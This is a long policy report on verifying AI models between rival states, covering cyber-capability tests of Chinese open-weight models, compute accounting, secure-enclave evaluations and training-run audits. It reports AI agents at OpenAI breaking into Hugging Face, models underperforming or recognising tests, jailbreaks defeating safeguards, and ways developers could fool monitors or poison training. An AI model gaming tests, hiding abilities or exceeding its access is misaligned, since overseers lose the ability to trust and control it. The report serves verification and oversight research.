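The most worrying results concern its successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August and published the weights for two weeks later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that on 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing model, so its findings alone would not be enough. But Japan's AI safety institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it was more than twice as capable of writing attack code as the previous model, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's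 *Chinese-Made Open AI "GLM-5.3" Has More Than Twice Its Predecessor's Attack-Code Ability* (2026). This kind of cross-checking is possible because the weights are published, and a Chinese institute could run the same model and dispute the results.

### Are the American tests fair?

There are good reasons to suspect the motive behind CAISI's 2025 report. CAISI produced it under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the centre, called reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Many Chinese readers will see such work as part of a campaign. In September 2026, the editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, a Chinese magazine, made that charge about a report on Chinese AI by CNAS, a Washington think tank, writing that the alleged security threats ultimately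 serve to lobby the American government to suppress China.

Some of CAISI's results favor the models it tested, though, so they don't look like pure propaganda. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than other models of similar ability, and no publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. NIST also states that CAISI committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 in advance, which counters the suspicion that it picked the tests on which the model did worst. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 had looked roughly level with the leading American models.

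The method's weaknesses matter more than the motive. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the safeguards of the American models with their companies' outer filters switched on. That comparison is fair for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but not for a customer of Z.ai's service, which may have filters too. CAISI warns that tests through the companies' interfaces could give different results.

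CAISI had the weights but did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, which an attacker could make. The capability scores may therefore be too low on tasks the model tended to refuse. This probably made little difference on the attack-building tasks, since the model didn't refuse them.

Small choices in testing can also change the scores. Scores on the mathematics tests fell by 5% to 10% without a special prompt that Z.ai recommends. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in a joint British and American assessment two weeks later. Results can also depend on the language of the test. According to NIST, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a test in English would have missed most of the censorship.

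No set of prompts can rule out a hidden behaviour, even when the evaluator has the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. The committee's report opens by comparing the models to Huawei's telephone equipment and is plainly an argument for action against China. But the committee is right that ordinary evaluations can miss such differences, and they can miss hidden behaviours in American models too.

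### What if companies publish fewer weights?

Kimi K3 gives an idea of what American evaluators would lose. Moonshot offered the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

The institutes still learned something useful about Kimi K3's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended network by itself. But the estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, and had a wider margin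 of error than the estimates for other models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Outsiders can't rerun the comparison because, as Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the institutes did not name the American models.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, every American test would have to go through the companies' own interfaces. CAISI avoided those interfaces when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models. A company can keep the test questions it receives and train on them. It may also recognise the tester's account and make the model answer more cautiously, or close the account. CAISI would have to choose between exposing its private tests and using only public ones.

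China's draft export catalogue would not stop companies from publishing weights, since it promises automatic licences for doing so, but companies may still become more cautious on their own. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An analyst quoted by Baptista and Chen of Reuters knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for a delay. Z.ai also planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. If the published weights lack some of those functions, a test of the weights will understate what Z.ai's best version can do.

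UK AISI points out that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Publishing fewer would therefore be good for safety, but it would leave foreign evaluators with fewer weights to inspect. A government that wants dangerous models kept private will need another way to inspect them.

### The model nobody declared

The completeness problem is that an inspector can confirm every statement on a list and still not know what the list leaves out. For example, even a perfect evaluation of GLM-5.3 would provide no information about a model that an army had trained in secret.

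For AI, the most practical outside check is to count computing power. Training a large model takes a great many chips, which are physical objects that leave sales records and use electricity. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into first accounting for all the work done in known data centres, then looking for hidden data centres or large collections of chips scattered over many sites.

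The accounting works like a household budget. Take a country with 500,000 known AI chips, and suppose that each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice, or 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. In a month of 720 hours the country can perform:

500,000 × 720 × 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> ≈ 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The country declares how it used them:

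| | Operations (× 10<sup>26</sup>) |
|---|---|
| Capacity of the known chips | 5.2 |
| Declared training | −2.0 |
| Declared work for customers | −2.4 |
| Declared repairs and idle time | −0.5 |
| Remainder to explain | 0.3 |

The remainder is only about 6% of the total, but that is still 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A country could have used it to secretly train the hypothetical sparse model from the discussion of export law, which has 2 trillion weights and takes 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

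An outsider's estimates aren't nearly precise enough to catch this. If the chips actually achieve 45% of their maximum speed instead of 40%, the country has another 6.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a month, enough for three more such models. A state could also overstate its declared work. To catch that, inspectors would have to recompute samples of the declared training, which requires the state's cooperation, as does putting meters inside its data centres. The declaration is itself a form of help, because without it the inspecting state can estimate only the first line of the budget.

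Uncounted chips are a separate problem. In this example, 10,000 of them would be 2% of the country's stock and could train the same model in under two months. They would draw about 15 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do.

Counting chips is still worthwhile because it limits how much a country can do in secret. A country that can hide only 10,000 chips can't secretly train a model that needs 200,000, unless it is willing to wait for years. The inspecting state can decide how large a secret training run it could tolerate and then work out how accurate the count has to be.

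### How soon could better checks be ready?

The Oxford report and the paper by Baker and colleagues are the most thorough studies of what states could verify. Both conclude that checking rules on large data centres is possible in principle but not yet in practice. Miles Brundage contributed to both, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

*Verification for International AI Governance* rates several kinds of agreement as they stood in 2025 and as they might stand after five years of serious effort.

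| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

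An agreement on dangerous models would mostly fall under rules on data centres, and states could not yet verify compliance with those rules. The Oxford researchers think verification could become possible within a few years if governments install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a jointly verified data centre that can run confidential checks.

The scenario is deliberately difficult. A developer can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms quickly reduce the number of chips needed. Armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that treaties must also cover. These assumptions make the optimistic conclusion about data centres more persuasive, but it still depends on governments making a serious effort, and five years from 2025 is a long time at the current pace of AI.

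Baker and colleagues also aim for checks that work against a state determined to conceal a violation, but only when the violation uses thousands of chips for several months. They propose six layers of checks. Three use hardware:

- security features inside the chips that keep a record of their work;
- devices that read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use, combined with secure computers that recompute samples of the declared work.

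The other three, which could start soonest, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Interviews and almost all of the hardware need the host's consent.

Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the hardware layers until engineers have made substantial progress. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a serious attack. Security features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the inspecting state would have to trust the chips' makers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, replacing the 500,000 chips in the example would cost $15 billion. External devices look more attractive because engineers could add some of them to existing chips rather than replace them.

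Using several checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss 40% of violations, all three together miss about 6%. But the three checks that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and spying) are not very independent, because a state can weaken all three by staffing a secret project with a small, loyal team. A combination of chip counts and human sources would be harder to defeat.

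### Smaller dangerous models

Counting chips works only while dangerous models need a lot of them. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that takes two months to train on 10,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on 625 chips 32 months from now. Those chips would draw about one megawatt, less than many hospitals use. Satellites would not pick them out, and 625 is well below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues consider.

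A developer can also skip most of the work by starting from an existing model. GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). An inspector who looked only for large training runs from scratch could have missed the change that worried CAISI and Anthropic. In this kind of training, the model spends much of its time attempting practice tasks, which can look from outside like ordinary work for customers. An inspector would need to count all computing, including work the owner describes as serving users.

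Someone who only wants to misuse a published model needs even less computing, because removing its refusals takes very little and a small group of chips can then run it. An inspecting state cannot realistically find every such group of chips, at home or abroad.

The largest data centres will probably still produce the most capable models first, so watching those centres can give some warning, though it may be short. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

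## Can a foreign evaluator test a model without receiving a copy?

An evaluator can test a closed model without a copy by sending questions through the developer's interface, but the developer's computers then receive the questions. If the evaluator asks for the weights instead, the developer risks losing the model. Engineers can avoid both problems by running the test in a secure enclave, where neither side can read the other's files. In August 2026, an institute in Singapore used this method to test a model from Google. The method works for a small model and cooperative partners, but two rival states would still have to agree on who guards the computer.

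### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of "mutual privacy", because each side needs information that the other wants to hide. The developer hides the weights, and the evaluator hides the questions, and sometimes the marking method, so that the developer can't train the model to pass.

Test questions often end up in a model's training data by accident, because developers collect enormous amounts of text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 31 models as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of them. It can also happen on purpose. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. Volkswagen could hardly have written that software without knowing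 the test procedure in detail. Cheating would be easier for an AI developer, which usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the machine throughout.

Some developers promise not to keep an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator can't check whether they keep that promise. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used only a "semi-private" set of questions on OpenAI's o3 and did not send their fully private set through the company's interface. The developer also reasonably wants to watch the evaluator to make sure it stays within the agreed limits, but watching reveals the questions.

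### A test in six steps

A chip with a secure enclave contains secret numbers that its maker burned in at the factory. The chip uses them to sign statements, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data.

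The steps below combine the procedure of Trask and colleagues with a similar one from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the developer has a 2-terabyte model and the evaluator has 500 questions on hacking.

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights and hands it over as a commitment. The evaluator does the same for the questions. Neither can now swap files without the other noticing.
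2. Both sides read the program that will run the test, and the enclave loads it. The chip measures every layer of software, from the startup code to the test program, and signs the list of measurements. This is the attestation. Each side compares the list with measurements it worked out by building the same software from the public source code. Each also sends the chip a fresh random number to include in the signed statement, so that nobody can pass off an old one.
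3. The statement contains a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the enclave. Each side uses it to encrypt its own files and sends them in.
4. The program checks the files against the two fingerprints and stops if they differ. Once both sides have approved the run, it puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
5. The program releases the agreed result, such as "below 40 out of 100", in a signed statement that also contains the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program. Nothing else comes out.
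6. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the temporary key. Anything left in memory or on disk is now unreadable.

The second step assumes both sides can read all the code. A developer may refuse to show its code, because the code that runs a model reveals the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out passages. A checking tool confirms that the hidden passages call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, a hidden line may multiply two tables of numbers but may not open a network connection.

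This protects the questions, but the hidden code could still make the model answer badly, even if it consisted entirely of multiplication. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used enclave design, says that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". The evaluator would also want to know that the developer uses the same hidden code to serve customers.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

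The fingerprint makes this fairly easy to check if the developer also serves customers from enclaves. In the system Schnabl and colleagues designed, the signed test result goes into a public register. When the developer loads a model to serve customers, the enclave computes its fingerprint and won't start if it doesn't match the one in the register. Every answer then comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model. A foreign inspector could check these statements through an ordinary customer account without learning anything about the weights.

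Companies are already building much of this for other reasons. Microsoft has a service that runs models in enclaves and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Anthropic has published a design meant to protect its weights and its users' data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a private service of this type. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard that would go further by making weights open only on approved hardware, though its public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of real chips.

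Requiring a matching fingerprint may be too strict, because developers often compress a model before serving it, which changes its bytes and therefore its fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues get around this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which then signs a statement linking the two versions. But the compressed version may be weaker. In their trial, it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. A tester looking for dangerous abilities should insist on testing the strongest version that anyone will use.

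The weights are also only part of the system a customer uses, so the signed statement has to cover filters, tools and standing instructions too. The check doesn't cover computers that give no attestation, so a company could serve the tested model to the public and run a different one for the army.

### The trials so far

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's model. The trial therefore didn't test Anthropic's models, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It also used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's secret test. The researchers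 could also see the model's whole architecture.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving. The two organisations were friendly and the test had only five public questions, so two governments could easily need months to approve a real one.

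*Attestable Audits*, a paper by Cambridge researchers, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The model ran in an Amazon enclave that had no AI chip and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip outside an enclave. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on the AI chip. Running without an AI chip therefore made the test more than 20 times as expensive, and the enclave then roughly doubled the cost. The researchers expected that chips with built-in enclaves would remove most of the slowdown and extra cost, and later trials have confirmed this.

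In June 2026 the company Tinfoil and the Brussels think tank Pour Demain showed that an enclave can hold a much larger model and let an evaluator look inside it. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes running GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips while a program copied out its internal activity. The enclave slowed this work by about a third, compared with about 7% for ordinary use. Recording the activity requires far more messages between the main processor and the AI chips, and the enclave has to encrypt each one. This is Tinfoil's account of a service it sells, but a slowdown of a third would not trouble a government.

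None of these trials protected a real secret. The first trial that did was in the summer of 2026, when two outside groups tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, used prompts from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test owned by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and neither evaluator could see the weights. AVERI decrypted and marked its own results and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight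 and Governance* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't judge how well the test itself worked.

| Trial | Model | Test | Chips | Real secrets at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | 5 rows of public biology questions | One Nvidia H100 | None |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 500 prompts from each of three public tests | Ordinary processors | None |
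| Tinfoil and Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Recording internal activity | Eight Nvidia H200s | None |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Private prompts | One Nvidia H100 | Weights and prompts |

The Singapore test comes closest so far to what rival states would need, because a national institute tested a foreign company's closed model without receiving the weights or giving up its questions. But it relied heavily on trust in Google. Trask and colleagues admit that they could not rewrite all of Google's code using open-source parts, so nobody outside could inspect everything that ran. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code. Google, the model's developer, also provided the computer and took part in the verification, since its own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI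 knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, but a Chinese evaluator probably would not.

The model also fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 such chips. Trask and colleagues call encrypted clusters of many machines the next milestone. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster might leak details of the model.

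### How much can leak through a slow link?

An enclave might have an undiscovered flaw, so a useful second defence is to limit how much data can leave the building. This requires only a simple device on the outgoing cable, which works even if the enclave fails.

Suppose that the only link out of the test site carries one megabit a second, and a thief gets control of it. The 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits:

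16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 16,000,000 seconds ≈ 185 days

At one megabit a second, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days. If the thief first compressed the weights to half a byte each, it would still take three months. A week-long test would end long before then.

Releasing only agreed answers is far safer still, because a thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most a thousand bits. Even if every answer secretly encoded a piece of the weights, a thief would need 16 billion tests of that size to collect the whole file.

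Short secrets are easier to leak than weights. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about the length of one sentence. That is useless for stealing weights, but it can be enough to reveal the best idea in a training recipe. The number of layers in a model, if it is below 256, takes eight bits. A full recipe of 100 pages, at 2,000 bytes a page, is 1.6 million bits and would take 1.6 seconds to send over the slow link.

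| What leaks | Size in bits | Time at one megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 8 | 8 millionths of a second |
| A thousand yes-or-no answers | 1,000 | A thousandth of a second |
| A 100-page training recipe | 1.6 million | 1.6 seconds |
| 500 test questions of 1,000 bytes each | 4 million | 4 seconds |
| The weights | 16 trillion | 185 days |

The slow link therefore protects the developer much more than the evaluator, whose secret questions are also short enough to leak through it. It does little to prevent distillation either. At four bytes per token, one megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, or 2.7 billion a day, and the American agencies' complaint against Chinese companies was about billions of tokens. If the model's written answers are allowed out, the limit has to be thousands of times tighter, or the agreement has to cap the total number of tokens.

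To protect short secrets, the developer has to read the test program carefully before approving it and check that each answer it reports is for an agreed question. A single line of code that reports "yes" when the model has more than 100 layers could easily go unnoticed among thousands of others.

### What if someone breaks the enclave?

In 2025 several research groups showed that a person with physical access to a server and the right equipment can get secrets out of current enclaves. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel among those at risk. Intel (2025) replied that its product was not meant to stop attacks of this type. AMD likewise assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack the chip, though it has begun adding some defences.

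That assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from Microsoft. It fails when the state under inspection owns the data centre, because that state has the best physical access to the machine and plenty of money for equipment. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

The damage from breaching the enclave depends on where the machine is. If it is on the evaluator's premises and the evaluator breaches it, the evaluator can copy the weights, and the developer can't take that copy back. If it is on the developer's premises, a breach exposes only the test questions, because the developer already has the weights. The evaluator can write new questions, at some expense, so there is a strong reason to keep the machine in the developer's country.

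A developer that breaks its own enclave might also forge the result. If it extracts the chip's signing secret, it can sign a statement that the model scored 12 out of 100 without running the test, and the attestation would look genuine. The evaluator would then need another way to be confident that nobody had tampered with the machine, such as posting its own guard beside it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that these attacks require physical access to the machine, so enclaves in tightly guarded buildings are much safer.

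Software can also go wrong without any attack on the chip. Miller describes an experiment that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards the reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only enclave-based services. Three providers are a tiny sample, and the episode doesn't establish that anyone broke an enclave, since a prompt can leak before it reaches one.

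### Chips from one country

Trask and colleagues say that enclaves still require a user to trust that the chip's maker and the computer's owner will not work together against them. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. For a Chinese developer whose model runs on Nvidia chips in an American data centre, the chip's maker and the computer's owner would both be companies under American law.

Trask and colleagues note that although the chip's lowest layer of software is closed, it is the same for every customer, so the operator can't use it to target one victim. This addresses the worry about a dishonest cloud company, but it wouldn't reassure a government that suspects every chip of that type has a hidden weakness, which an intelligence agency could exploit at any time.

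One remedy is to run the same test twice, on an American-designed enclave and on a Chinese-designed one, and accept the result only if both agree. Schnabl and colleagues note the drawback, which is that both machines then hold the secrets. Suppose that each machine has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the other. The chance that a cheat could forge both results is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

But the chance that at least one machine leaks is:

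1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Running the test twice, on different machines, makes a forged result much less likely but nearly doubles the chance of a leak. That could be worthwhile if both machines stay in the developer's country, where the evaluator's questions are the main thing at risk, but not if either machine is abroad.

### Looking inside the model

All this works best when the result is a score. White-box tests, without which evaluators have little hope of finding hidden aims, produce far more data. If a model represents each token as 10,000 two-byte numbers at each of 100 layers, a complete record of its internal activity over 1,000 tokens takes 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes), compared with seven bits for a score out of 100. A skilled analyst with many such records could learn a good deal about the model's design, and perhaps rebuild parts of it.

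An evaluator could do the analysis inside the enclave and release only the conclusion. For example, a program could look for a pattern linked to deception and report how often it appeared. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a standard set of measurements that an evaluator may request, with a checkpoint that limits what leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the enclaves were ready for use, but the measuring layer was only a design and still had to be built and tested. Part of that layer was built in the Tinfoil trial.

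But research of this kind rarely goes to plan. The British team that looked for underperforming models repeatedly changed its mind as it examined the evidence, so it would have struggled to list every measurement in advance. If each new idea needs approval from both governments, an investigation that took 240 hours could take years.

An AI system could do the exploring instead. *Auditor in a box* proposes putting an open-weight model in the enclave as the auditor. It could read everything, investigate anything suspicious and report only the agreed conclusions, and shutting down the enclave would wipe its memory. Both sides could examine the auditor beforehand. But because its weights are public, a dishonest developer could also practise against an identical copy until it found a way to fool the auditor. The plan also assumes that the auditor behaves as both sides expect, which is close to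 what the inspection is meant to establish about the other model.

Fine-tuning, the best method so far for exposing hidden abilities, should be easier to run inside an enclave. The program could train a copy of the model on the evaluator's examples, test it, report the score and delete the copy. None of the four trials included this.

### A room with a guard

The simplest alternative needs no special chips. The evaluators visit the developer, leave their phones at the door, work on the developer's computers under supervision and take home only notes that both sides have checked. Lawyers and auditors already use such "clean rooms". They also use what Brundage and colleagues call "clean teams", whose members may see a rival's secrets because they have no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

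AI companies have started to allow such visits. In the summer of 2026, investigators for METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices after AI agents there had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, which would have been very hard with a list of measurements fixed in advance. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI beforehand excluded how the behaviour arose in training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes on-site reviews as promising but underdeveloped, and says that most outside evaluations still give no access to a company's live internal systems.

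A supervised room protects model weights very well, since nobody can memorise 2 terabytes. It protects a training recipe badly, because a visitor can remember one. It doesn't protect the evaluator's questions, as the host owns the keyboard, the screen and probably a camera in the room. Evaluators should therefore bring questions they are willing to retire after one use.

The host could also connect the room to a less dangerous model than the one it sells. A fingerprint of the model would reveal this only if the evaluator could be sure which computer had calculated it, so the evaluator again needs a way to trust the machine.

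### A data centre that both sides trust

The most ambitious option is a small data centre that both governments help build and guard. Scher and Thiergart define a mutually trusted data centre as one that all parties are confident will not leak, and they call it "a tall order". They want it mainly to repeat parts of declared training runs, but it would suit evaluations equally well.

Such a site would combine most of the defences described so far. Each side could buy some of the chips from ordinary stock and take a random few apart. Guards from both countries could watch the machines day and night, so that neither country could tamper with them alone. Enclaves would stop either side's engineers from reading the other's files, and a single slow cable would limit how quickly data could leave the site.

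It could also settle whether the model has been deleted, which is otherwise hard to prove. A 2-terabyte model fits in the memory of two servers with eight H200 chips each. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, those 16 chips cost $480,000. A government could afford to have a machine shred the drives and crush the chips after every important test, while both sides watched.

| Option | Risk to the weights | Risk to the questions | Freedom to look inside | What the evaluator must trust |
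|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ordinary interface | Low | High | None | The developer |
| Enclave at the developer's site | Low | Moderate | Agreed measurements only | The chip's maker, and the developer not to attack the chip |
| Supervised room at the developer's site | Low | High | Wide, if the developer allows it | The developer's computers |
| Jointly guarded data centre | Moderate, because the weights leave the developer | Low | Agreed measurements, or more under supervision | Its own guards and checks on the hardware |

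Testing at a neutral site, such as one in Geneva or Singapore, would mean sending the weights abroad. China's draft catalogue would require a licence to do that with an unpublished model. The host government could also seize the machines in a crisis. It would be safer to test American models at a site in the United States and Chinese models at a site in China. If Beijing then seized the Chinese site, it would get the American test questions and Chinese weights that it could have obtained anyway.

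No two rivals have built anything like this. Scher and Thiergart list trusted data centres among the projects that need years of research and should start early. A government that wanted one could begin with a single jointly guarded server, an open-weight model and public test questions. Mistakes would not reveal either side's secrets, and the two teams of engineers could learn how long they need to agree on a program.

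## Can a developer prove how a model was trained without showing the data?

A developer can come close to proving how a small model was trained without showing the data. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and an inspector checks it by recomputing a few randomly chosen pieces in a sealed place. In September 2026 two researchers reported doing much of this for a model with 2 billion weights. Nobody has done it for a model a thousand times larger, or between rival states. Even an accurate record shows only which data the developer used, not whether that data is harmless.

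### A record that someone else can recompute

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a training transcript for every large model. The transcript would contain the data in training order, the settings and code, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Resuming training from one saved copy with the same data and settings produces nearly the same next copy, so an inspector can test one stretch of training, called a segment, without repeating the rest.

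A full check would go like this:

1. Before training, the developer hands over fingerprints of the data and settings as commitments. It creates the starting weights with a public random-number program.
2. During training, it saves the weights at the end of each segment and hands over their fingerprint.
3. The inspector then picks segments at random.
4. The developer loads the weights, data and code for those segments into a sealed site. Computers there check the files against the fingerprints, rerun the segments and compare the results with the saved weights.
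5. Only the agreed answer leaves the site.

The order of these steps prevents several kinds of cheating. A developer that knew which segments the inspector would pick could run only those honestly. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore bases the random choice on a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a public blockchain. Committing to the data early also makes it hard to invent a false history that ends in the real model, because the developer doesn't yet know what the final weights will be. Without a rule about starting weights, the developer could also claim that the model began with its final weights and was never trained.

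Shavit also wanted AI chips to record fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments, so that a developer would have to produce a matching training transcript for any fingerprint an inspector found. This would help inspectors detect undeclared training runs, which a transcript alone cannot reveal. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart estimated that such logging was one to five years away.

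### How many segments does an inspector need to check?

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1% of segments are false and 300 are checked, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. This chance doesn't depend on the length of the training run, so a run ten times as long needs no more checks if the same share of segments is false.

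| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula assumes that the developer can't predict or influence which segments are checked, that the inspector recognises every false segment picked, and that the record covers all the training that went into the model. If recomputation exposed only half of the false segments, 300 checks would catch the 1% fraud 78% of the time.

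If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find it only 3% of the time. One false segment could be enough to do harm. Research cited in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a model hardly grows with the model's size. A few hundred documents would easily fit into one segment.

Recomputation is also expensive for a large model. The hypothetical sparse model from earlier sections took 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. If the developer divided the run into 10,000 segments, 300 of them would take 3% of that, or 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. At 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per chip per hour:

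5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ (1,000 chips × 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 375 hours ≈ 16 days

The sealed site would need 1,000 chips for about 16 days. At the earlier assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost $30 million. A government could afford that, but it is far more than a jointly guarded server would cost.

Shorter segments would reduce the computing but increase the storage. Ten thousand saved copies of a 2-terabyte model take up 20,000 terabytes. Each copy also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for every weight, and these can take up more space than the weights. *SciCheck* saves space by drawing segments after each pass through the data and letting the developer delete the others. This helps less with large language models, which may be trained on most of their data only once. If the developer knows the total number of checks, it can also count how many remain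 and wait until the end to cheat.

### Cheaper tests for every segment

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests practical enough for an inspector to run on every segment of a training run. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved it every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments.

Choi and colleagues' main test relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it was just trained on. If the developer claims that certain documents were used in segment 7 of training, the model's advantage on those documents should jump at the end of that segment and then slowly fade. Testing 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Choi and colleagues also derived the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint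 of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset would change both, so a developer can't easily find a second, innocuous dataset that fits the same model.

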